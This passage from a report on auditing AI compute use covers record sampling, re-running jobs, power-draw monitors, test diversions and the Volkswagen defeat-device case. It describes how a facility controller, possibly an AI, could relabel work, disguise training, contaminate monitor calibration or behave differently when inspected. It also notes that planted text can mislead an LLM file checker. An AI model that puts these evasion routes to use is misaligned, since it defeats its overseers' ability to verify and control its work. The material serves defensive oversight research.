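The formula slightly understates the chance, because it allows the auditor to draw the same record twice. Without repeats, 56 records give 95.4%.

When there are many records, the number an auditor needs to check depends on the share that is false and hardly at all on the total. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of records, and 3,000 checks give the same chance for 0.1%. A site with a billion records therefore needs about as many checks as one with a million if the same share is false. But a fixed amount of misuse is a smaller share of a larger site's records, so it takes more checks to find. If project A were ten times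 the size and 4,200 hours were still false, the auditor would need to check about 570 records instead of 56.

A sample big enough to detect relabelled use may be too small to measure it. The auditor would expect to find about three false records among the 56, which gives an estimate of roughly 4,300 falsely labelled hours, with a 95% range of about 900 to 12,000. To estimate the amount to within 1,000 hours, the auditor would have to check nearly 700 of the 1,600 records.

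### Weighting by size, and drawing fairly

Real job records vary in size, so a sample that gives every record the same chance of selection can miss a few large false ones. Suppose the 4,200 false hours were in four records of 1,050 hours each, and the other 75,800 hours were in 1,516 records of 50 hours each. A sample of 56 records would include at least one of the four only about 14% of the time.

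The auditor can avoid this by drawing hours instead of records. They number the project's accelerator-hours from 1 to 80,000, pick 56 numbers at random and check the record that contains each one. Since 5.25% of the hours are false, the chance of finding a false record is again 95%, whether the false hours are in four records or 84. Financial auditors do the same with amounts of money. If a record is only partly false, the auditor has to check the selected hour itself, because the rest of the record may be accurate.

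The sample must also be random. Picking jobs that look suspicious can be a useful extra check, but the formula doesn't apply to a sample chosen that way.

The auditor should draw the sample only after the controller has committed to the records, for instance by sending out a hash of them. If the controller knew the sample in advance, it could make those records accurate and leave the rest false. The random numbers used to pick the sample should therefore come from the auditor or a public source, such as a lottery draw held after the hash arrives. Cankaya's design lets the auditor pick further samples at any later time, as long as the operator keeps the underlying data.

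### Running part of a job again

An auditor can test whether a computing job produced its recorded result by running part of it again. AI training usually saves copies of the model's state at intervals, called checkpoints. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the work between two neighbouring checkpoints chosen at random. For a finished model that answers requests, the auditor can re-run a random sample of them. The same approach works for a physics simulation that saves its state, or for a program that examines many possible drug designs one by one.

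To make this possible, the operator has to keep:

- the code, with the version of every software library it used
- the input data, in the order that the job used it
- the checkpoints or, for a finished model, its exact weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves)
- the random seeds, which are the starting values for any random choices
- the type of chip and the way the job was divided among chips
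- the batch size (how many inputs the chips processed together) at each step.

Some settings affect rounding when a finished model answers requests. According to Cankaya, only one of these, the batch size, changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) shows that outsiders can check a complete training run by re-running its steps. Its developers released a language model with all its pretraining data and code, and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can re-run any step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result. Exact repeatability made the main calculations several times slower than in a standard setup.

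A successful re-run shows that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded result, but the auditor also needs to know that nobody could have written the record without doing the work. Baker and colleagues list further checks, such as whether the training data was in a random order and whether each checkpoint shows memorization of the data the model had just seen. Researchers have tested these methods only to a limited extent, and Baker and colleagues do not rule out new ways around them.

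Re-running a job also can't show which project it was for. If the operator kept accurate data from the job but booked the job to the wrong project, the re-run would still match. So in case 2, the auditor has to show the job's inputs to project A's owner and ask whether they belong to the project. If the operator has no working data for the job, the re-run will fail, which is itself a finding.

### Why honest runs differ

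Many programs don't give exactly the same result twice, even with the same inputs and seeds. Chips round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the answer. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

For language models, the order of calculations often depends on how many requests the server is processing together. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with identifying this in September 2025 as the main cause of differing outputs. The lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large model with random choices switched off and got 80 different answers.

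Operators can remove the variation, but doing so usually slows text generation. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving language models, have recently added modes that always add numbers in the same order. Its own method generates text normally, recalculates it in a fixed order before release, and goes back to correct any mismatch. *Vosti* (2026) describes another system that, on an NVIDIA H200 chip, generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable modes, but more slowly than SGLang's repeatable modes and the normal modes of both programs.

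### Setting a tolerance

If the operator doesn't use a repeatable mode, the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for language models, which generate text in short pieces called tokens. At each step, the model scores the possible tokens, and the usual software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. With the operator's seed, the auditor can reproduce the random numbers.

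The auditor feeds the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and calculates the totals again. For each token:

difference = total for the auditor's choice − total for the recorded token

If the choices match, the difference is zero. Suppose the auditor's copy gives "warm" a total of 8.31 and "hot" 8.29. If the record contains "hot", the difference is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it contains a word with a total of 3.10, the difference is 5.21, which is much harder to explain.

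A single odd token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the differences over many tokens, capping extreme values. To set a limit for this average, the auditor first makes the same measurement on runs known to be correct, including some on every type of chip and software they consider acceptable. They then choose a limit that these runs rarely exceed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models, using nine setups per model and about a million tokens per setup. Some setups were correct but used different chips or software. Others contained deliberate faults, such as storing the model's weights with less precision than claimed, which reduces the computing resources needed to run it. In correct runs, more than 98% of tokens matched the check. When 4-bit weights replaced the claimed 16-bit ones, about 300 tokens were enough to separate faulty runs from correct ones almost perfectly.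 Smaller faults took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 for reduced precision in the model's working memory. The method also remained accurate against a simple attempt to disguise lower precision, while a cruder test did little better than guessing.

Accepting more kinds of hardware made small faults harder to find. When the tolerance for the largest model covered different chips, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness or a bug that affected 1% of tokens. It detected both when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the operator. One correct setup of that model differed from the reference about as much as a setup with a real fault, so the researchers did not extend the tolerance to cover the correct setup. An auditor may also have to decide whether to accept a difference that large, preferably before seeing the results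 under audit.

In the paper's second method, the operator saves a compressed sample of the model's internal calculations. Two tokens can then be enough to detect 4-bit weights. This method can show that the saved calculations fit the recorded words, but not that the model generated those words.

None of these experiments involved jobs booked to the wrong project. If a record in case 2 listed text as the output of project A's model but a different model had generated it, the differences would probably be large. The record would pass the test if project A's model had generated the text for somebody else.

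### Adding up the verified work

The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose compares verified jobs with the available chip time, so the auditor needs to know how many accelerator-hours those jobs explain. Baker and colleagues give one formula:

accelerator-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

An operation is one basic calculation, such as an addition. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose each accelerator has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. At 40% utilisation, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. If project A's verified jobs needed 1.09 × 10^23 operations, they account for about 75,800 accelerator-hours, which leaves the 4,200 missing hours in case 2 unexplained.

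However, the result depends heavily on the utilisation that the auditor assumes:

| Assumed utilisation | Hours explained | Hours unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 79,800 | 200 |
| 40% | 75,800 | 4,200 |
| 42% | 72,200 | 7,800 |

An error of two percentage points can hide nearly all of case 2 or almost double it. Baker and colleagues recommend erring on the high side, so that an operator can't gain hidden capacity by running jobs more efficiently than the auditor expects. But honest operators may then be unable to explain all their hours. If all 80,000 hours had gone to project A, assuming 42% would still leave 3,800 unexplained. The auditor of a single hall can reduce this problem by timing the sampled jobs when re-running them on the same type of accelerator.

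*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a simpler audit for cloud companies. Twice a year, each company would report how many operations each customer used, calculated as peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators. The company would also compare each customer's jobs with the accelerator-hours on its bills. The comparison could catch bookkeeping errors but not case 2, because the company's job log and bills would both show 80,000 hours for project A.

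Chips may also perform more operations than a job needs. During training, repeating a calculation is often faster than fetching the stored result from memory. An auditor who knows the total number of operations the chips performed then has to separate legitimate repeats from undisclosed work. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of performed to declared operations. Suppose project A's honest ratio is 1.2 and the auditor allows 1.3. Other work could then make up about 7.7% of the performed operations without exceeding the cap, which is more than all of case 2. Requiring a ratio of exactly 1 would close this gap but make training much less efficient. The problem is smaller when a finished model answers requests, because the performed and declared counts are normally equal.

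The declared figure may be too high. To check it, Baker and colleagues suggest looking for jobs that appear more than once, searching the code for calculations that don't affect the result, and re-running intermediate steps as well as final outputs. They consider the code search the hardest of these checks. Estimating the number of operations performed from electricity use is a separate problem, because the same power can support different amounts of computing.

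### Confidentiality and cost

To re-run a job, the auditor's equipment needs the customer's code, data and sometimes the model, which may be trade secrets or contain personal information. Such checks require computing facilities that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" between rival states.

Cankaya proposes doing the work on isolated computers inside the operator's building. The operator, the auditor and a third party would each supply a set. All three sets would receive the same inputs, and no result would leave unless all three produced the same one. A normal result would contain only the hashes of the records checked. Each side could also use fast AI chips that it doesn't fully trust, by giving them the job's inputs but not the claimed answer, so that they couldn't copy it. For a commercial audit, one isolated server that both sides have inspected may be enough.

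Some checks require judgement about what the work was for. Cankaya cites *Agentic Witnessing*, in which a language model reads private files and returns only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Limiting the answers this way helps keep the files' contents private, but somebody could plant text in the files to mislead the model, so its answer shouldn't be the only evidence.

The operator also has to store the data until the auditor has drawn and checked the sample. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' requests adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of answering them. Privacy is the greater concern, because some AI companies promise certain customers that they will keep no data. The operator could delete the data within days if no discrepancy appears, or large customers could store their own. The auditor could also choose a random sample from the hashes, so that the operator stores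 only the matching data for later checks.

Re-running a sample takes fairly little accelerator time. Repeating all 56 sampled jobs in full would take 2,800 accelerator-hours, or 3.5% of project A's total. If the checkpoints are close enough together for the auditor to re-run only the selected hour of each job, the check takes 56 accelerator-hours, or 0.07%. Checking text from a language model takes even less time per token. Karvonen and colleagues note that a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, because it can handle many tokens at once.

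Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually let the auditor confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing any private data. Karvonen and colleagues consider the method impractical for now, citing an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer on a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya uses the same published measurement, 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model, but is more optimistic because he assumes one proof for the whole finished text, while the 18-day estimate assumes a separate proof for every token.

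On that assumption, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, an operator with 200,000 chips could show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of its requests were false. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times the size. The proofs also work with whole numbers, so they would still need a way to allow for rounding differences between honest runs.

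## Recognising computing work from its power draw

Re-running a job gives the auditor strong evidence but requires the customer's code and data. The auditor can measure a chip's power draw without either. The meters described so far add up energy, and in case 2 that total is correct. Faster readings also show how the power changes from moment to moment, which depends on the kind of work the chip is doing.

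Suppose project A declared its work as inference (running finished models to answer requests), but the 4,200 relabelled accelerator-hours went to training a new model. Inference and training might both draw about 1 kW on average. But training repeats a cycle of three phases: a forward pass that produces an answer, a backward pass that works out how the model's weights should change, and an update that changes them. Inference has only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update most clearly distinguishes training from inference. Memory speed probably limits this phase, so the chip does less calculation and its power dips briefly.

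An auditor might be able to learn from power readings what kind of work a chip did and how much of it. Research so far has been much more successful at identifying the kind of work than at measuring the amount.

### Learning from labelled examples

One approach is to train a classifier on labelled power recordings of AI training and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and took about 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models in training and inference as well as 25 other workloads. Their classifier, a random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees. It separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings, so cheaper equipment might be good enough.

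The two researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the hardest. Adding a rule that checks for the dip during the update raised that to at least 98%. Because they designed the rule with the hardest disguise in mind, this figure is weaker evidence of how well it would work on disguises nobody has tried. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

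*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chips' own sensors instead. NVIDIA chips can report nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, a classifier using these readings distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. When the researchers trained it on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. An auditor may therefore not need examples from every type of chip.

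Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which they invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to catch them. Of 20 families of disguise, only five had a detection rate below 90% when the classifier had not been trained on them. The hardest to detect came from the last round, in which the evader knew the classifier's inner workings, and the classifier caught 43–87% of those. After it was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case.

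These readings reach the auditor through software that the operator controls, so they fail the tests for an independent meter. In the data hall, the controller could replace them with readings from a week when it reported its computing honestly. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering and signs them, and if the auditor can verify the monitoring program. An outside probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's avoids this problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

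Even a small error rate matters in a large hall. In case 2, training takes up 2.5% of the machine time. If a classifier caught 98.9% of it, as Rahman and Tajdari's did in ordinary tests, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training work, it would flag about 4,150 accelerator-hours of training and 5,000 of non-training work.

### Comparing the current with recordings of declared work

An auditor can instead record the power draw of the declared work and flag anything that looks different, which requires no examples of training or of ways to disguise it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a current probe, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling.

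A program learns what declared work looks like from one part of the reference recordings. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score for being unusual to any five-second window that takes only a few splits to separate from the rest. Kimpson used the other part, also recorded during declared work, to set the alarm level so that 5% of the windows in that part would exceed it. The monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the level, so a single odd window does not trigger it.

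With a complete reference, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden in five ways. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a separate test day with 188 complete episodes of training hidden inside declared inference, the shortest lasting 5.1 seconds. The monitor caught all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. But 47 of them began while an alarm was already on, and Kimpson counted these as caught because the monitor seldom flagged the gaps between episodes. The test day included only one of the five ways of hiding training, and the results for the other four come from recordings made while Kimpson was developing the method.

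A classifier trained on the same chip also caught all 188 episodes, so the new check's main advantage is that it needs fewer examples. Classifiers can fail badly on work that wasn't in their training data. Kimpson trained another classifier on separate recordings that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design. It caught only 0.6% of the windows in the hardest hidden run and misclassified all of the declared prompt reading as training. The workloads in those recordings differed from the ones under test, so this result doesn't show which approach is better in general.

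The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idle:

- In 8.35 hours of idling, it raised one alarm.
- In 0.475 hours of text generation, it raised none. So short a test only shows that the rate is probably below 6.3 alarms an hour.

If each of the 1,000 accelerators in the data hall had a monitor that raised an alarm every 8.8 hours, the auditor would receive about 19,000 alarms a week. This estimate is based on a single alarm, so the true number could plausibly be from about 500 to 100,000. An auditor would need a much longer trial on busy chips before using the check across a hall.

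The auditor could start with fewer probes. If the relabelled training moved evenly around the hall, a probe on one accelerator would record about 4.2 hours of it in the week. If it stayed on the same 25 accelerators, the auditor would need probes on about 112 randomly chosen accelerators for a 95% chance of covering at least one of them.

An alarm from this check means the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. When Kimpson ran other undeclared computing on the chip, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarms. The check therefore suits case 2 better, since the relabelled work there could be anything. But it might miss relabelled work of the declared kind. If the 4,200 hours went to generating text for another customer with a similar model, the current could look much the same.

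### When the reference recordings are wrong

A mistake in the reference can make the check fail either loudly or silently. A loud failure raises alarms on declared work, so the auditor notices it. A silent failure misses hidden training without raising any alarm. Kimpson produced both by leaving declared work out of the reference:

| Recordings used for learning | Recordings used to set the alarm level | Hidden training | Declared work |
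|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reading, text generation, idle | Text generation, idle | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation | Text generation | 164 of 188 episodes began during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation | Text generation, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the last row, the program had never learned to recognise idling, so it gave idle windows very high scores. Those windows also helped set the alarm level, and they raised it from 0.569 to 0.786 without anyone cheating. The hidden training scored below the new level, so the monitor could no longer detect it.

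Training that runs during the reference recordings can have the same effect. It raises the alarm level if it gets into the recordings used to set that level, and the program learns to treat training as normal if it gets into the recordings used for learning. In Kimpson's tests, a small share of training in either part made the monitor miss some hidden training and made declared work less likely to trigger an alarm. An auditor therefore can't take the absence of alarms as a sign that the monitor works.

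This is a serious risk in an AI-controlled facility because the controller normally decides what each accelerator runs. While recording the reference, the auditor should remove an accelerator from the controller's control, start the declared programs in person, and make sure nothing else can run. Kimpson also recommends recording over several days. In a rough test, a reference recorded over a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of text generation on other days.

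Running some known training can reveal a broken monitor. The working monitor flagged all of the ordinary training that Kimpson gave it, while the silent one in the table flagged 0.17%. But a faulty monitor can still pass this test. When training had contaminated the alarm level, the monitor flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work. The test should therefore use training that is about as hard to recognise as the hidden work the auditor is worried about.

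All of these results come from one chip running a small language model with 168 million parameters (weights). Large models have thousands of times as many, and their training spans many chips. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, and the recordings did not include the hardest disguise from the two earlier studies. The least suspicious window of hidden training only narrowly exceeded the alarm level, scoring 0.658 against 0.629. Different calibration data could have raised the alarm level to as high as 0.641. A real hall may run dozens of models under changing demand, and the reference would have to cover them all.

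### Looking for a training rhythm at the hall's meter

Attaching a probe to every chip would be expensive, so researchers have also asked what a single meter for a whole site could detect. In large training runs, many chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results. Their combined power drops by around 30% during each exchange, which happens about once a second.

The rhythm drifts as parts overheat or slow down. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore borrowed a method from sonar that can follow a changing frequency. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and measures how far each frequency in a frame stands out from the typical level. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

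score = average over frames of (how far the chosen frequency stands out − penalty for moving since the previous frame)

A rhythm whose frequency drifts scores high because the path can follow it, while ordinary inference scores low because no single frequency stands out for long.

In simulations of a data centre whose operator did not try to hide its training runs, this method detected at least 96% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% after moderate drift. The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so a billing meter that reports every half hour would be useless.

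Only one of eight disguises was very effective against the method. In its strongest form, that disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. The auditor can detect more by watching for longer and multiplying the evidence from successive periods, much as in the earlier odds calculation. After a day, this caught 87% of the runs that used the strongest form, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day-long run. Some of the remaining 13% would probably never have set off the alarm. In small training experiments, the strongest form needed 93% more computing than honest training to reach the same result.

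These figures depend on how realistic the simulation is. Kimpson and colleagues took the training part from a model based on published measurements, but built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with measurements from a real site. The method also detects any strong rhythm in the right range, and both large batches of inference and the circuits that manage a chip's power can produce one. Equipment that smooths a site's power for the benefit of the grid could remove the signal, so the meter should be between that equipment and the chips.

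In the data hall, detection depends on how the 4,200 hours were arranged. If all 1,000 accelerators trained together for 4.2 hours, a fast meter on the grid feed would probably reveal it. If 25 accelerators trained all week, they would make up 2.5% of the computing load. The simulation includes several smaller training runs as permitted background, each drawing about 1.25% of peak power, so the grid meter probably wouldn't reveal the 25-accelerator run. A fast meter on each rack would be much more likely to reveal it, because 25 accelerators fill a rack.

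### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

Counting operations is harder because the energy needed for one operation varies. The power drawn by a chip is roughly:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead includes power that the chip uses even when it isn't calculating. An electricity meter measures only the left-hand side, so many combinations of the other three quantities fit the same reading.

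Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the energy per operation varies on an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip. Number format had the largest effect, with a change from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones reducing the energy by a factor of about 13.5. The values of the numbers changed the energy by a factor of up to 1.88, because some calculations switch more transistors than others, while the location of the data in memory changed it by only 4%. Chip voltage also affects the energy, perhaps by a factor of 1.5, but they could not vary it. The most energy-intensive operation used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the least used 0.79, a ratio of about 25.

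Knowing the number format helps, but it is not enough to determine how many operations were performed. With 16-bit numbers, the energy still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. An accelerator in the data hall uses 3.6 million joules in an hour. Ignoring overhead, that is enough for about 1.6 × 10^18 to 3.3 × 10^18 operations, and even a perfect meter would not narrow this range.

### How much hidden work a power reading allows

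Kimpson and colleagues calculated the largest amount of hidden computing that an auditor can't rule out from an energy reading. They assumed that the auditor has a trustworthy meter, knows how many operations the operator declared, and has confirmed that those operations ran in the declared number format.

The auditor can't object to any total that honest work might have used. The highest such total is:

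highest honest energy = highest energy per operation × declared operations + highest overhead

If the declared work actually ran at the lowest energy per operation and with the lowest overhead, there is a gap between the energy it used and the highest honest total. Hidden work could account for the gap. Dividing the gap by the least energy that a hidden operation needs gives an energy limit:

energy limit = [(highest − lowest energy per operation) × declared operations + (highest − lowest overhead)] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

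The hidden work must also fit on the chip. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, at most 1 − h of its time is free. Hidden operations in a faster number format could make more use of that time, so:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × speed of the hidden format ÷ speed of the declared format

This formula gives the capacity limit as a share of the chip's capacity in the declared format. Dividing the energy limit by the same capacity makes the two limits comparable, and the bound is the smaller of the two. More declared work raises the energy limit, because there is more energy whose use is uncertain, but it lowers the capacity limit.

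On the A100, the least energy for a hidden operation was 0.51 picojoules, the fastest format ran at twice the declared speed, and the uncertainty in overhead added 0.26 to the energy limit. If the declared work uses 42% of capacity, the limits are:

energy limit = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

capacity limit = (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The bound is highest where the two limits meet, at 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. It can exceed full capacity because capacity is measured in the slower format. If the declared work used 20% of capacity, the energy limit would hold the bound to 0.69 times capacity, and at 80% the capacity limit would hold it to 0.40.

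The figure of 1.16 may be too pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once. To test how much of the gap hidden work could fill, Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule on another A100 that performed hidden operations equal to 0.41 of capacity, and its total energy still passed as that of honest work. The true worst case for a meter with a confirmed number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

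Further knowledge lowers the upper figure, with each step in the table building on the one before:

| What the auditor adds | Check or assumption | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the number format of the declared work | Check | 1.16 |
| Re-runs the declared work to measure its energy, with the original chip's clock speed and use of memory known | Check | 0.34 |
| Limits hidden work to two measured kinds of language-model calculation | Assumption | 0.071 |
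| Takes the overhead to be that of a chip already in use | Assumption | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work removes most of the doubt about its energy per operation. But the voltage changes with the clock speed, and auditors have no deployable way to observe the clock speed independently. Without that observation, re-running leaves the bound at about 1. The bound of 0.34 also assumes that the auditor's chip and the operator's differ by only about 0.05 picojoules per operation. Three more A100s showed differences close to that, but the researchers did not compare different types of chip.

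The third step has the largest proportional effect. The 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which is not useful computing. Calculations from a real language model needed at least 2.53 picojoules, so the same spare energy would cover only about a fifth as many operations. This step is reasonable if the auditor is concerned only about hidden language-model work like that measured, but other useful computing might need less energy.

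Even the lowest bound, 0.059, would be too loose for case 2. If it applied to the whole hall, it would allow about 9,900 accelerator-hours of hidden work at full speed. The 4,200 relabelled hours, at 40% utilisation, are equivalent to only 1,680 hours at full speed. The study also covers only one chip, and nobody has extended the bound to a whole site.

### Why one result is strong and the other weak

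The two studies reach different results because they use different information. Kimpson's check finds almost all hidden training on a chip from the shape of its current, measured about 200,000 times a second. The probe responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure total energy. The other study finds that power can't rule out a whole chip's worth of hidden work, but its bound uses only total energy.

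They also set different standards. Kimpson tested particular training programs that did not adapt to the detector, while the bound covers any calculation the chip could perform, including useless ones, and assumes an operator who controls everything except the meter. A detector can do well on every test case and still guarantee nothing about other cases. Nobody has reported testing the schedule that reached 0.41 against Kimpson's check, so it is unknown whether the check would have detected it from its shape.

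In the data hall, alarms based on the shape could still help measure the relabelled work in accelerator-hours, even though they can't count operations. If monitors on 25 accelerators stayed in alarm all week, the auditor would have a first estimate of 4,200 accelerator-hours. The times of the alarms would also show which of project A's job records to check first.

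## Testing the audit itself

A week without alarms may mean that the report was correct, or that the audit has stopped working, like the power monitor that silently missed all of Kimpson's hidden training. To tell which, somebody has to deliberately create a discrepancy that the audit should detect.

A test diversion is a known, authorised misuse of resources staged to test the audit. Airports have long used similar tests. According to HSToday, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers in the US, regularly tries to sneak guns and simulated bombs past its own screeners. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed these tests several times, and the problems it found would probably recur in a data hall.

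### Staging a test diversion

The hall's owner supplies the machines and electricity, so it has to authorise the test. Whoever relies on the audit, such as a regulator, should agree too. An engineer who knows the hall's electrical limits needs the authority to stop the test at any moment.

The people who run the audit shouldn't design its tests. In 2016, GAO reported that an independent contractor had checked one of TSA's covert testing programmes and found that TSA's own data probably overstated how well its screeners performed. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations drew the lesson that people who probe a system for weaknesses should be independent of it.

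Before starting, the test team writes down what it will divert, when, how much, and what will count as a detection. It then gives a hash of the plan to an outside party. That way, nobody can later pass off a real diversion as a test, or quietly drop a test that the audit failed.

The test diversions should include the smallest one that the auditor claims to detect. For the example hall, this might mean running 25 accelerators for a week, with some smaller tests to find where detection starts to fail. The team should pick the racks and start times at random and include nights and holidays. GAO's *Aviation Security* describes a similar approach that TSA's inspectors adopted in 2016, using quantitative methods to design their tests so that the findings might apply to airports nationwide.

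One way to stage the diversion is a physical test, in which the team runs the accelerators in rack 41 without going through the controller. This tests everything from the rack meter to the person who reads the alarm. But an honest controller may notice the extra power and report it, leaving no misstatement for the audit to find. In that case, the team can keep the original report and remove the entry from the copy the audit staff receive.

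The other way is to insert the misstatement into the data. TSA tests its X-ray operators this way by projecting fictional guns and explosives onto images of real baggage, as FEDweek describes. In the hall, the team could add 4.2 MWh to the week's feed reading or change the project name on a few job records, again only in the copies that the audit staff see. Inserted tests take almost no effort, so the team can run them often, but they can't reveal a broken meter or an unlisted cable. A few physical tests a year should cover those.

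To imitate case 2 physically, project B's owner could agree to run some of that project's jobs under project A's account. Project A's owner would also need to consent, and would need to get the machine time back afterwards.

Keeping the test secret from the controller may be the hardest part. The controller may be able to read staff email, calendars, maintenance orders and the job queue, so auditors have to keep the plan off every system it can search. An account named "audit-test" would also reveal the test.

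The staff who read the alarms shouldn't know either, because they would watch more closely on the day of the test. GAO's covert testers give agencies no advance notice. GAO's *Investigative Operations* followed concerns that senior TSA managers were leaking information about covert tests to screeners. TSA's Office of Inspection doesn't tell local or headquarters officials about its tests, according to TSA's *Covert Testing*. In a data hall, two or three people might need to know, and at least one of them should be on call throughout the test in case staff mistake it for an emergency.

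### Scoring the result

An alarm alone shouldn't count as a detection, because if the staff dismiss it as a meter fault, a real diversion would continue. A stricter rule would require someone to open an investigation within a set time and identify the right rack or project. The team also has to compare test weeks with ordinary ones, since an alarm that sounds every week would seem to catch every test.

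The team should record whether the meter, the calculation, the alarm level or a person caused the audit to fail. GAO found in 2008 that TSA's inspectors did not systematically record the causes of failed tests, or the practices behind higher pass rates. Officials replied that a failure can have several causes. By 2019, GAO had also found that TSA in some cases took up to seven months just to assign an office to start fixing a weakness. After a repair, the team should run the same kind of test again, then disclose the completed tests so that the auditor can remove the diverted energy from the accounts.

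### What 20 detections out of 20 prove

If the audit catches every test, the true detection probability could still be below 100%. The usual way to express this is a 95% lower bound, which is the detection probability at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20 tests, this gives 0.861. An audit that really caught 86% of such diversions would have a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row, and a worse audit would have a smaller chance. Missing even one test lowers the bound noticeably:

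| Tests | Caught | 95% lower bound on detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 20 | 86% |
| 20 | 19 | 78% |
| 20 | 18 | 72% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |
| 93 | 92 | 95% |

A good audit will often miss at least one staged diversion in a series of tests. The weekly balance with an alarm at 2.2 MWh detects a 4.2 MWh diversion 93% of the time, so it would catch all 20 diversions in a series of 20 only about 23% of the time. A team that always reports perfect scores may be staging diversions that are too easy to detect.

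The bound also applies only to diversions like those staged. If all 20 tests involved running 50 accelerators for a week, each would use 8.4 MWh, and the weekly balance would catch practically all of them. But it raises an alarm in only about 15% of weeks when five accelerators are diverted, and it can't detect relabelled use at all. If the team instead divided its 20 tests equally among four kinds of diversion, detecting every one would support a bound of only 55% for each kind. Those bounds still wouldn't cover untested kinds, which somebody who wants to hide work will look for.

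Twenty week-long physical tests with 25 accelerators would use 84 MWh, or about $8,400 at an assumed price of $100 per MWh. If each test lasted one hour, they would use 0.5 MWh in total. That would be enough to test the rack meters, which respond immediately, but far too little to test the weekly balance.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

An audit can pass all of these tests and still fail if the party it checks behaves differently during inspections. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the US with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health.

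According to the EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognized a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. These closely matched the official test procedure, in which a car on laboratory rollers follows a fixed pattern of speeds and nobody needs to steer it.

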